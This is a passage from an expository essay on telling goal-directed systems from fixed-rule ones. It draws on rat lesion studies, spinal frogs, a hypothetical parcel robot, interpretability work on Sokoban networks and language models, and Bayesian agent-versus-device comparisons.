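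People also differ in how well they can scale their timing. *Musical expertise generalizes to superior temporal scaling* had people tap out a sequence in Morse code, and musicians were better at changing its speed. This difference is not a reason to think the other participants cared less about the task.

### Rats that keep time by moving

An animal can also time its actions very accurately without an internal timer it can adjust. In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) rewarded rats for pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. According to Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015), the rats needed 10,000 to 15,000 trials to learn this, and each found its own series of movements that happened to take the right time. One might scratch the wall, while another made a movement like a DJ spinning a record. Bence Ölveczky,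 who heads the laboratory, assumes that the rats never knew the task was about an interval.

The researchers then destroyed the rats' motor cortex, which most neuroscientists would have expected to ruin a learned skill. On the first day back, the rats repeated their personal routines. *Neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution* (Ölveczky, 2015) reports that the lesion had a significant effect in only 1 of 11 rats. But when the researchers destroyed the motor cortex before training, the rats never learned the task, even after months of practice.

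In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) studied which connections to the striatum, a deeper part of the brain, rats need to learn and perform the task. To count as having learned it, a rat needed an average gap of 630 to 770 milliseconds, within 10 per cent of the target, with a standard deviation of less than a quarter of the average. Unimpaired rats reached this standard after about 18,600 trials on average. Rats with silenced connections from the motor cortex to the striatum had not reached it after 30,000. Silencing those connections after training made no difference, but silencing the connections from the thalamus to the striatum destroyed the skill.

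A trained rat can hit a 700-millisecond target with a routine it can hardly change, so accuracy at one interval is not evidence of flexible timing. If the experimenter moved the target to 1,000 milliseconds, a system that could adjust its timing would stretch its movements by 43 per cent, while a rat relying on its routine should keep pressing at 700 until it learned a new one.

The lesions show which parts of the brain the routine depends on, but they also leave open whether the rat performed it to get water. To find out, an experimenter would have to let the rat drink its fill first and see whether it still did its DJ movement.

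The motor cortex matters more for some skills. *Sensorimotor Cortex Commands the Performance of Skilled Movement* (Neuroscience News, 2016) reports that mice stopped in the middle of a trained task when researchers briefly switched off this area, and resumed when its activity returned. This need not contradict the result from Kawai and colleagues, who deliberately chose a task that needs no dexterity. The methods also differ. A sudden shutdown can disturb areas connected to the one switched off, while a rat with a lesion has days to recover before its next test.

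### Putting the parts in a new order

Karl Lashley argued in 1951 that fast sequences of movements cannot be reflex chains, because the sensation of one movement arrives too late to trigger the next. A pianist's fingers may make 16 strokes a second, or one every 62 milliseconds, but a person needs about 125 milliseconds to react to a touch, so two more strokes would go by before the pianist could react to the first. Lashley also pointed to slips such as typing "thses" for "these". The first *s* comes out before the *e* that should have triggered it, so it must already have been prepared.

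The argument from speed is not conclusive, because some corrections, including those in speech, are much faster than a deliberate reaction. Lashley had another argument that does not depend on speed, which is that the same movement is followed by different movements in different sequences. After *e*, a typist goes on to *s* in one word and *n* in another, so the sensation of having typed *e* cannot determine the next letter on its own.

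Lashley's arguments rule out a simple chain, but many other fixed systems remain possible. A music box, for example, plays fast passages without waiting for feedback, yet it always plays the same tune. The test should therefore check whether the system can rearrange its sequence when the task requires it.

In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) trained rats to make three presses on a set of three levers in the right order. Some rats practised one order until it was automatic. Others got a new order every six trials, with lights showing which lever to press next for the first three trials, and had to remember the order for the other three. If a rat never presses the same lever twice in a row, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible orders, so guessing succeeds about 8 per cent of the time.

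After the researchers destroyed the motor cortex, five of the six rats that had practised a single order regained their old level within days. The seven rats with changing orders fell to about the level of guessing, both with the lights and from memory, and had not recovered a month later. They could still press single levers easily, and their mistakes were mostly going to the wrong lever. If a rat practised a fixed order alongside the changing ones, the fixed order depended on the motor cortex too. Two rats can therefore make the same three presses by different means, and a film of the presses would not show the difference.

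Mizes and colleagues call the changing orders "flexible", and they are more flexible than a single routine. But a rat that goes to whichever lever is lit is following a stimulus-response rule, and repeating the order from memory adds only a short memory to that rule. The experimenters chose every order. To test whether a rat could choose one itself, they would have to switch off the lights, let the rat find out that one lever now has to come before another, and leave it to work out the rest of the order.

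Touch can redirect a sequence as well. Neuroscience News' *Study Reveals Set of Brain Regions That Control Complex Sequences of Movement* describes mice that licked at a target that moved through a series of positions. When the target took a different course, the mice could quickly switch to another sequence after feeling its position with their tongues. They had trained on the task, so this too could be a set of stored alternatives, but it shows that an animal can switch sequences partway through.

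### Corrections that serve a purpose

In 1984 the psychologist Scott Kelso and colleagues found that speakers corrected a disturbed movement differently depending on the sound they were trying to make. As a speaker's jaw rose for the last sound of "bab" or "baz", a device unexpectedly pulled it down with a force equal to the weight of about 600 grams. Saying *b* requires closing the lips, while saying *z* requires bringing the tongue close to the ridge behind the upper teeth and doesn't depend on the upper lip.

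When the jaw was pulled down as the speaker said "bab", the lips compensated within a few hundredths of a second, and the tongue did not respond. When the speaker said "baz", the tongue muscles worked harder instead of the lips. Listeners heard no distortion in either word. The lips compensated the first time the jaw was pulled, so the speaker had not learned the response during the experiment. In another experiment, the researchers pulled the jaw at different points in the movement, and the upper lip responded only if the jaw was closing.

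A reflex that always lowered the upper lip when the jaw dropped could not produce these results, because the pull was the same in both words and only the intended sound differed. But a speaker has said *b* and *z* countless times, often with food in their mouth, and may have a stored correction for each. The experiment shows that an intention can select the correction, but it doesn't show whether the speaker works out the correction in the moment.

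Todorov and Jordan (2002), in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*, offer a general account of which errors a system should correct. In their model, the best controller is the one with the lowest expected cost over the whole movement:

J = E[Σ (xₜᵀQₜxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ)], summed over the time steps t.

Here xₜ is the state of the body and the target, and uₜ is the set of commands to the muscles. Qₜ sets the penalty for each kind of error at each moment, and R sets the penalty for effort. The commands are noisy, and stronger commands are noisier. Every correction therefore takes effort and adds error, so the controller should correct only errors that threaten the goal. Todorov and Jordan call this minimal intervention in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* (2002).

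The lips make a convenient example. Suppose they are 12 millimetres apart, and the speaker usually closes them by raising the lower lip a = 8 millimetres and lowering the upper lip b = 4. The controller can add a correction u₁ to the lower lip and u₂ to the upper. With c standing for the combined penalty for effort and noise, the expected cost, leaving out any constant, is

(a + b + u₁ + u₂ − 12)² + c(u₁² + u₂²).

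Setting the derivatives to zero gives

u₁ = u₂ = (12 − a − b) / (2 + c).

If a pull on the jaw leaves the lower lip 3 millimetres short (a = 5) and c = 0.1, each lip should move a further 1.43 millimetres. That leaves a gap of 0.14 millimetres, which soft lips will close. The upper lip makes up almost half the shortfall, although nothing has pulled on it. If the lower lip rises only 6 millimetres but the upper lip comes down 6, the formula gives no correction, because the lips meet even though each is 2 millimetres from its usual position.

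The theory predicts that repeated movements will vary a good deal in ways that don't affect the result and very little in ways that do. An observer can measure this variation without disturbing the system. If the parcel robot's speed between plate and door differs from trip to trip but its arrival time at the door does not, it is probably controlling its arrival time. Qₜ can also change with time, so an error may matter at one moment and not at another. A robot a metre behind its usual position needs no correction if it will still reach the door while the door is open.

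But an optimal controller need not contain a goal. In models of this type, an engineer can work out the best responses in advance and store them as gains, which are numbers that convert each estimated error into a command. The finished controller multiplies the errors by the gains and adds the results, but it doesn't contain the cost function used to calculate the gains. If the task changes, the controller keeps correcting the errors that mattered in the old task. An observer can also easily find a cost function that makes a given movement optimal after the fact, so the observer should write the cost function down first and then predict what the system will do in a new task.

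### The spinal frog

The clearest case of a well-judged correction without a plan comes from spinal frogs, whose spinal cords have been surgically disconnected from their brains. A spinal frog still wipes an irritant off its skin, as James's headless frog did with acid. If each patch of skin triggered a fixed leg movement, the frog could reach an irritant on its knee or back, but it would miss one on its foreleg when the foreleg had moved.

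Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman (1980) electrically or chemically irritated the skin near the end of the foreleg, with the foreleg in various positions. Some frogs lay on a flat surface and others hung in the air. In each wipe, the hind leg first moved to an intermediate posture that was the same wherever the foreleg was, then to a final posture that depended on the foreleg's position. The frog adjusted its aim to its body position without help from the brain.

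The adjustment was simple. In the final posture, the frog had fully extended every joint of the hind leg except the hip, and the hip angle varied with the position of the foreleg. A rule that sets the hip angle from the foreleg's position could account for most of the adjustment. The hip angle also varied from one wipe to the next, so the frog did not repeat exactly the same movement. When the irritant was on the frog's back, the leg went through different intermediate postures but ended in the same pattern of final postures.

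The frog does much of what people look for in goal-directed movement. It reaches the same result from different starting positions, varies the details, and uses information about where its limbs are. But it does this in a situation its spinal cord evolved to handle. Anyone who takes a well-aimed correction as proof of a goal would have to say that the spinal cord has one, and could say the same of a robot arm that follows a moving part on a conveyor belt.

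The usual tests cannot show whether the spinal cord has a goal, namely a clean foreleg. If the experimenter washes off the acid, the frog should stop wiping whether it wanted a clean leg or was only responding to the sting, because washing removes both the sting and the reason to wipe. A devaluation test would have to leave the sting in place but make its removal unwanted, and nobody knows how to do that for a spinal cord. The frog is therefore most useful as a control. If a spinal frog could pass a test of timing or coordination, passing the same test does not show that a robot has a goal.

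### The door

Scheduling is harder for a system because it has to prepare for an event that has not happened yet. The parcel robot covers the 8 metres from the plate to the door in 8 seconds at its usual speed. If the door is open from 10 to 13 seconds after the press, the robot would arrive 2 seconds early, so it has to wait or slow down to between 0.62 and 0.8 metres per second. If the door is open from 4 to 7 seconds after the press, the robot has to average at least 8/7 (about 1.14) metres per second.

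Suppose the robot hurries to the quick door, waits at the slow one, and delivers the parcel both times. The rule "run at top speed, then wait" can produce the same behaviour without good judgement or any information about the delay. With a top speed of 2 metres per second, the robot reaches the door after 4 seconds. If the door is open, the robot drives through. If not, it waits another 6 seconds until the door opens.

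To detect this rule, the observer has to make early arrival a disadvantage. A safety sensor could keep the door shut as long as anything is standing still within 4 metres of it. The robot that follows the rule now reaches the slow door after 4 seconds, stops, and keeps it shut by standing there. A robot that knows about the sensor and the delay could drive at a steady 0.7 metres per second and arrive after 11.4 seconds, when the door is open.

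A designer could patch the rule so that the robot waits just outside the 4-metre zone until it sees the door open. From there it needs 2 seconds at top speed, so it gets through the slow door 12 seconds after the press and the quick one after 6. The observer can then keep the slow door open for only 1 second, from 10 to 11. The patched robot still sets off at 10 and arrives at 12, a second after the door has shut. To get through, it has to leave the edge of the zone between 8 and 9 seconds after the press, when the door is still shut and the robot can see no signal to go.

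This tests scheduling, but a timer set to 8.5 seconds would pass. The observer should choose the delay at random after the robot is built and programmed, and show it on a display at the plate. Even then, a robot could pass by using a short formula. If the display shows that the door will open in D seconds and stay open for one second, the robot should leave the edge of the zone at D − 1.5 seconds. A robot with this formula will be on time for every delay it can physically meet, even when nobody wants the parcel.

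### Timing and the goal together

Keeping time well, even on a difficult schedule, shows only that the robot has a skill. It becomes evidence about a goal when the robot follows the schedule where the goal requires it and ignores the schedule otherwise.

The simplest check is to vary the delay and whether the robot needs the door independently. The observer puts a second copy of the display at the start and sets it to 10 seconds on some trips and 18 on others. When the corridor is closed, the longer delay should make the robot pass the door 8 seconds later. When the corridor is open, the trip should take 10 seconds with either setting. A robot that slows down in the open corridor because the display reads 18 is responding to the number. If someone cancels the parcel, neither the number nor the corridor should affect what the robot does.

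In a harder version, the robot must choose between waiting for the door and taking the corridor. Suppose crates in the corridor lengthen that route to 20 metres, which takes 20 seconds at the usual speed. On the other route, the robot takes 5 seconds to reach the plate, the door opens D seconds later, and the robot then takes 1 second to reach the shelf. The total is D + 6 seconds, as long as D is at least 8. If only the arrival time matters, the robot should take the door when D is 10 (16 seconds against 20) and the corridor when D is 18 (24 seconds against 20). The two routes take the same time when D is 14.

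A designer could program the robot with the rule "above 14 seconds, take the corridor", so the observer should then move the crates to change the length of the corridor route. If that route is now 26 metres long, the break-even delay rises to 20 seconds, and the robot should go back to using the door at a delay of 18. A robot with the fixed threshold will still take the corridor and arrive 2 seconds later than it would have through the door. If the robot gets all of these right on the first attempt, it is comparing routes by when each would get the parcel to the shelf. Closing the corridor could not show this, because the robot would have only one route left.

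## Fourth step: look for the goal and the plan inside the system

A robot that chooses correctly between the door and the corridor could still be looking up its answers in a table written by someone who foresaw the new delays and crates. Arghal, Chen and colleagues point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) that a system that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability, and that a system with some other goal may behave as its testers wish because doing so happens to serve that goal. The observer can therefore also look for what Okasha wanted, a state inside the system that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour.

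### Reading a state and changing it

Suppose the observer opens the parcel robot and finds a memory cell that contains "plate" on days when the corridor is closed. The cell might hold the robot's sub-goal, but it might also be a camera register that contains "plate" because a plate is in view, or a log of where the robot has been. If it holds a sub-goal, it should contain "plate" when the robot has a use for the plate, and before the robot sets off. If the observer then overwrites "plate" with "lever", the robot should drive to the lever and otherwise behave normally. Similarly, if a cell holds the top-level goal, changing it from "shelf" to "tray" should make the robot adopt whatever sub-goals lead to the tray.

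A neural network has no labelled cells. Its information is spread over hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations, and researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read it. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each possible answer k a score

score_k = w_k · g,

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights that the probe has learned for that answer. The probe's guess is the answer with the highest score.

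An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. An observer could estimate roughly how far the robot has driven from the temperature of its battery, even if nothing in the robot reads that temperature. A powerful probe can also compute the answer itself, just as an observer could work out the shortest route from the robot's camera image. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe small and training another one on the raw input for comparison.

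To find out whether the network uses the information, the observer has to change it. Merely keeping the robot away from the plate is weak evidence, because cutting the cable to the wheels would do the same, and nobody would conclude that the cable represented the plate. The evidence is much stronger if the change sends the robot to a place the observer named in advance, and an equally large random change does not.

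### Rats with a damaged striatum

The best-known work on rats uses a rather blunt change, damage to a whole region, and compares the upper outer (dorsolateral) part of the striatum with the upper inner (dorsomedial) part.

Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, damaged the dorsolateral striatum in some rats and gave others sham surgery. All the rats then learned to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules, which tend to produce habits. The researchers then devalued the sucrose for some rats in each group, which reduced their appetite for it to a similar degree in both groups. In a test without sucrose, the sham-operated rats pressed whether or not it had been devalued, while the rats with dorsolateral damage pressed less if it had. In another experiment that included rats with dorsomedial damage,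 again only the dorsolateral group pressed less after devaluation.

Brain damage had made these rats pass a test that intact rats failed, which is hard to explain by general clumsiness or a loss of interest. It suggests that the intact rats were also able to act on the value of the sucrose, but that a habit was controlling their lever pressing.

In 2005, Yin and colleagues reported the opposite effect in *The role of the dorsomedial striatum in instrumental conditioning*. Rats learned to press two levers for two different rewards, which normally keeps them goal-directed. Damage to the rear of the dorsomedial striatum before training abolished their sensitivity to both outcome devaluation and contingency degradation.

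Damage to the dorsolateral striatum before training can prevent a rat from forming a habit, but it does not show what happens to a habit that already exists. In *Inactivation of dorsolateral striatum enhances sensitivity to changes in the action–outcome contingency*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2006) therefore trained rats for ten days with the region working. They then changed the rule so that pressing delayed the sucrose. Rats adapted better if the researchers had temporarily switched off the region.

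Together, these experiments are strong evidence that rats can control the same lever press in two ways that depend on different tissue. They are weaker evidence that the dorsomedial striatum represents the goal, because removing a robot's camera would also stop it from finding the plate, even though the camera does not hold the robot's goal. To show that the dorsomedial striatum contains a state that represents sucrose, someone would have to alter that state and make the rat work for something else.

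Recordings from the dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum count against many researchers' later assumption that control gradually moves from the first region to the second as an action becomes a habit. In *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training* (2019), activity in the two regions differed early in training but was similar after long training, and the dorsomedial region remained engaged. *Coding Dynamics of the Striatal Networks During Learning* (2024) reports that activity in both regions supported performance at every stage of a spatial task. But recordings have the same weakness as probes, because a region can stay active during an action that no longer depends on it. These results therefore count against the gradual shift much more than against the lesion experiments.

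Inflaming a brain region can have the opposite effect to destroying it. In *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function* (2025), inflammation in the rear of the dorsomedial striatum kept rats goal-directed after training that usually produces habits. Those rats also worked longer when each reward required more presses than the last, so they may have wanted the sucrose more. A researcher who knows only that a region is "affected" therefore can't predict which way behaviour will change.

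Turner and Balleine (2023) note in *Stimulus control of habits* that researchers have had no accepted positive test for a habit. Researchers infer one when a rat fails the tests for goal-directed action, but a rat can fail for other reasons. Turner and Balleine trained rats to make one response to one signal and a different response to another, both for the same reward. After the reward was devalued, the rats kept responding, and each signal still brought out its own response, as a stimulus-response link predicts. Someone repeating the lesion experiments could use this test to check that the intact rats had formed a habit.

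### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Researchers can alter an artificial network far more precisely than a rat's brain. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from reward over 250 million moves, on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. It had no built-in planning procedure or explicit model of the rules. Yet networks of this design solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps first, which suggests planning but could have another cause.

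Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might represent two things about each square, namely the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if ever. The correct answers depend on moves the network has not made yet. Each layer has 32 activations per square and there are five possible answers (four directions and "never"), so a linear probe needs only 160 weights. This probe did far better than one given the board itself.

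Plotted on the board, the probe's answers formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes a short path appeared first and a longer one replaced it when the short one proved impossible. When the network had to stand still for the first five steps, the probe's predictions of its later moves became more accurate during those steps, although the board had not changed.

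For the intervention, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for one box. The network normally takes the short route. They used the probe's own weights to write a different plan into the activations of particular squares:

g′ = g + w_k.

They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random weights of similar size.

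| Layer altered | Player takes the long route | Same, random weights | Box takes the long route | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights worked in up to a third of cases, so almost any push can sometimes drive the player off the short route. The probe's weights therefore had to be compared with random ones, and they did much better, especially in the last layer.

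In the successful cases, every box still ended up on a target, so the researchers had replaced the network's plan from inside without changing its goal. To find an internal state that represents the top-level goal, someone would have to make the network treat an ordinary square as a target and see whether it pushes a box there.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a Sokoban network to see how one path replaces another. The network stores future moves in particular groups of activations. Connections between these groups encode how each move changes a position, and they extend a path square by square. Suppose a path pushes a box right along a row with a wall on the fourth square. Obstacles have negative values, and the connections spread the wall's negative value back along the path. This erases the path's last few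 steps, and a path that turns off earlier can replace it.

This is means-ends reorganisation in a network whose connections stopped changing when training ended. The network can adapt its plan to a new wall because it learned how pushing works. If a push started moving a box two squares, the connections would still encode one square, and the network would probably keep making plans that no longer worked. It resembles a parcel robot that copes well with a closed corridor but not with a plate that has started to lock the door.

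### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one short piece of text at a time, so it can start a line without having settled how the line will end. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it completes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". The researchers found that internal features for candidate rhymes, including "rabbit", became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. According to Anthropic, they had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

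When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they put in "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. These changes redirected the ending only when made at the line break. The state was therefore present early, and altering it changed the ending as predicted.

An ending chosen in advance is only part of a plan, because the words in between also have to lead to it. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* therefore requires the same internal state to help cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, not "a". Some models met this requirement in simple cases like this, and removing the feature for the planned word changed what they wrote. With couplets, models often identified a rhyme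 early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

*What's the plan?* (2026) found stronger evidence of planning in 23 openly available models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Steering the models' activations towards another rhyme or answer affected both the planned word and the words leading up to it. The differing results are compatible if models can build a line towards a word an experimenter has inserted, but do so less often by themselves. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* found some support for this, since steering brought out more planning in larger models.

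A devaluation test would show whether "rabbit" is a sub-goal. At the line break, an experimenter could tell the model that the second line no longer has to rhyme. If "rabbit" was only a means to a rhyme, its feature should weaken, and the model should end the line with whatever word fits the meaning.

### A key without a door

Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes in a single system, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. They had it steer a marker through a grid written as text. The model saw the whole grid, reasoned briefly in words, and chose one move at a time. On plain grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, it made more mistakes as the grids became larger and more like mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

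In one variant, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in every trial, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were optimal. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of trials, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent. Only about 3 per cent of its moves were non-optimal, and 75 per cent of those went towards the key. In a third variant, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3 per cent of trials. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of trials, compared with 75.5 per cent on matching grids without a key.

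The model's instructions included the rule that it had to pick up the key before it could open a door, and a direction to fetch the key if a door blocked its path. Its perfect score with the door is therefore not evidence that it worked out the sub-goal for itself. The result fails the novelty criterion for a new sub-goal, as a robot would if its designer had told it what to do about plates.

The trials without the door are more informative. The model left the key alone in 83 per cent of them, so it was not following a rule to fetch every key. Its key-fetching depended mostly, but not entirely, on the door. Perhaps fetching the key was a sub-goal that persisted when it no longer served a purpose, as with the mice that ran to where the edge of an obstacle had been. Or the key itself may have attracted the model. Arghal and colleagues suspect a conflict between the task and associations from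 training, since keys usually mean progress in games. The instructions could also be responsible. They stressed the need for the key even when there was no door, so the model may have fetched it because it followed them too readily, not because the key attracted it.

We cannot tell from the figures which of these explanations is right. If the key lies down a side passage, most wrong turns near it will count as moves towards it, so the 75 per cent should be compared with the share of wrong turns in the same direction on the same grid without a key. The grids with two routes are a better control, because a model with no preference should take each route about half the time, but this model may have preferred the key's side even without the key. The paths it took with and without the key overlapped by 65.6 per cent on average, which suggests that the key made a difference. However, the model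 chooses its moves partly at random, so it would not repeat its path exactly even on an unchanged grid.

For now, attraction or an over-obeyed instruction explains the needless trips at least as well as a leftover sub-goal does. Three changes to the grid or the instructions would help distinguish these explanations. If the model is drawn to anything conspicuous, it should also detour to a letter that the instructions describe as a patch of paint. If it has a sub-goal of getting the key that is only loosely tied to using it, adding a locked door in an irrelevant corner should make it fetch the key more often. If it is over-obeying the instructions, the trips should stop when the experimenter deletes the sentence about needing the key.

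### What the probes recovered

Arghal and colleagues trained their probes on grids without keys or doors, so the probes cannot settle the matter. They do show what the model's activations contained on those grids just before and just after it reasoned.

One probe predicted what was in a square from the activations and the square's coordinates. When the probe was a small neural network, it got about 70 per cent of squares right before reasoning, and 75.7 per cent on 11 by 11 grids. A linear probe got 39.1 per cent right on grids of that size. The decoded maps were blurred. They usually placed the marker and the goal less than two steps from their true positions, even on the largest grids, but showed the walls poorly. After reasoning, accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 per cent.

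Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves together from its activations. It got the next move right in 41.5 per cent of cases using activations from before reasoning and 66.5 per cent using those from after. For longer sequences, the earlier activations worked better, and with them the probe got the first five moves all right in 7.3 per cent of cases. Arghal and colleagues interpret this to mean that, during reasoning, the model shifts from representing the broad route to representing the next move.

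The evidence for a long plan is weaker than the comparison with chance suggests. Random guessing would get five moves right 0.25⁵ of the time, or about 0.1 per cent. But routes contain straight stretches. Suppose a route continues in the same direction with a probability of 0.7 at each step. Someone who picks one direction at random and guesses it for all five moves would then be right 0.25 × 0.7⁴ of the time, or about 6 per cent, even if the system had no plan.

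The researchers also checked the model's moves against the decoded maps. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one, so some failures may come from a faulty map rather than a missing goal. But some of this agreement must be accidental, because there are only four moves and often two of them bring the marker closer. Overall, the model's moves suited the real grid better than the decoded map, so the probe had missed information that the model was using.

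To test whether the model used the information the probes had decoded, the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a run in which the marker or the goal was elsewhere. Changing a single layer never altered the chosen move in 456 attempts. Changing every layer at once always altered it, whether at the squares of the grid or just before the answer. The all-layer result is not very informative, because replacing the grid activations at every layer is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, and replacing all the activations just before the answer may only copy over a decision already made in the other run.

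The evidence that a plan guides moves is therefore much stronger for the Sokoban network than for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B may still use its map. The changes to single layers could have failed because later layers can reread the grid in the prompt and undo them. But nobody has yet connected the map in this model to its moves.

### Stronger models and success rates

Arghal and colleagues also tried a stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, on grids that stayed hidden until the marker came near. Like GPT-OSS-20B, it returned to places it had already been and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Arghal and colleagues did not give it the test with the missing door.

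A high success rate from a stronger model would not show whether its actions depend on a goal. GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 98.9 per cent of the time with the door gone, but that rate does not account for its needless trips to the key. A benchmark would have to make some goals worthless and some sub-goals useless, then count the actions the system stopped taking.

An experiment on the missing door could combine both kinds of evidence. Using grids with a door, the experimenter would train a probe to detect the model's internal state when it is about to fetch the key, and check that altering this state sends the model to the key or keeps it away. The experimenter would then remove the door. If the same state appeared before the needless trips to the key, and erasing it prevented them, the model would still be pursuing the key as a sub-goal after the key had lost its use. If the model went to the key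 without that state, something else about the key would be causing the trips.

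## Fifth step: weigh the evidence for an agent against a fixed rule

After the first four steps, the observer may have a mixed record. Suppose the parcel robot goes to the right plate on its first attempt and waits sensibly for a slow door, but once drives to the plate when the corridor is open. The observer can weigh this evidence with Bayes' rule, comparing the probability of the whole record if the robot were pursuing a goal with its probability if the robot were following a fixed rule.

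### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, worked out this comparison for any system that takes inputs and gives outputs step by step. They describe a device directly by how it maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. They don't compare one rule with one goal, but average over many of each. M_d is the average probability that the devices give to the recorded actions, weighted by how plausible each device was beforehand, and M_g is the same average for the agents. If agents and devices start out equally likely, then

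P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tried this in a grid world, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. A device registers only what is in the cell in front of it and which way it last moved. With six kinds of cell and four moves, that makes 24 contexts. In each context the device has some set of probabilities for the four moves, and Orseau and colleagues treat all such sets as equally likely beforehand. If the system visits context c T_c times and makes move i on T_ci of those visits, the devices give the record a probability of

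M_d = Π_c [3! × T_c1! × T_c2! × T_c3! × T_c4! / (T_c + 3)!],

where Π_c means multiplying over all the contexts. Consistent behaviour in a repeated context raises this number, because a device that has turned left at several walls will probably turn left at the next.

Each agent wants one of the balloons and knows the way. It makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and slips with probability ε. Nobody knows ε, so Orseau and colleagues average over every value from 0 to 1. If each of T steps has a single best move towards goal u, and the system makes that move T⁺ times, the result is

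π_u = (1/3)^(T − T⁺) / [(T + 1) × C(T, T⁺)],

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways of choosing T⁺ steps out of T. M_g is the average of π_u over the four goals.

The scores below are negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower score is better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
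| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Changed balloons on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The straight trip favours an agent by about 940 to 1, and the clumsy one by about 98,000 to 1. The clumsy trip was longer and its balloon was hard to reach, so it was unlikely to have been reached by accident. The random walk shows a weakness of the method. Guessing each move with probability 1/4 would have scored 138.6, better than either explanation. The method has to divide all the probability between devices and agents, so 0.92 only means that the device explained the walk less badly than the agent did.

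Whether the trip on which the triangle changed balloons favours an agent depends on what kinds of agent the observer allows. An agent that never changes its goal scores 92.14, far worse than the device. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the agents change goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, and the same movements then strongly favoured an agent. But allowing goal changes makes sub-goals harder to identify. If the observer lists the plate among the possible goals, a robot that goes to the plate and then to the shelf could have wanted the plate first and the shelf afterwards. The observer can't rule this out from that trip alone, and so still needs the trips with the corridor open.

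### Ten steps of the parcel robot

Suppose the parcel robot has four moves and four possible goals: the shelf, the tray, the cupboard and the charging station. On a ten-step trip, each step has one best move towards the shelf, and the robot makes that move every time. If its goal is the shelf, the probability of this record is 1/11. If the other three goals fit the steps so badly that they add almost nothing to M_g, then M_g is about 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44.

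The device side depends on how often the robot has been in the same context. If one context recurs at all ten steps,

M_d = 3! × 10! / 13! = 6/1716.

Since 1/44 equals 39/1716, the odds are 39 to 6 in favour of an agent, a probability of 0.87. If all ten contexts are new, the devices give each move a probability of 3! × 1! / 4! = 1/4, so M_d is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. The odds in favour of an agent are then about 24,000 to 1, a probability of 0.99996. A lookup table would need a separate correct entry for each of these contexts, and (1/4)¹⁰ is the chance of filling in all ten correctly at random.

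Even the 0.87 is too high, because an agent has a single unknown error rate, while a device can mix its four moves in any proportions. We can make the comparison fair by giving each device one preferred move per context and one overall error rate, like the agent's. In a single repeated context, the device then has a 1/4 chance of preferring the right move, so its score is 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44, the same as the agent's.

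| Different contexts in the ten steps | P(agent), original devices | P(agent), devices with a preferred move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 2, five steps each | 0.986 | 0.80 |
| 5, two steps each | 0.9996 | 0.996 |
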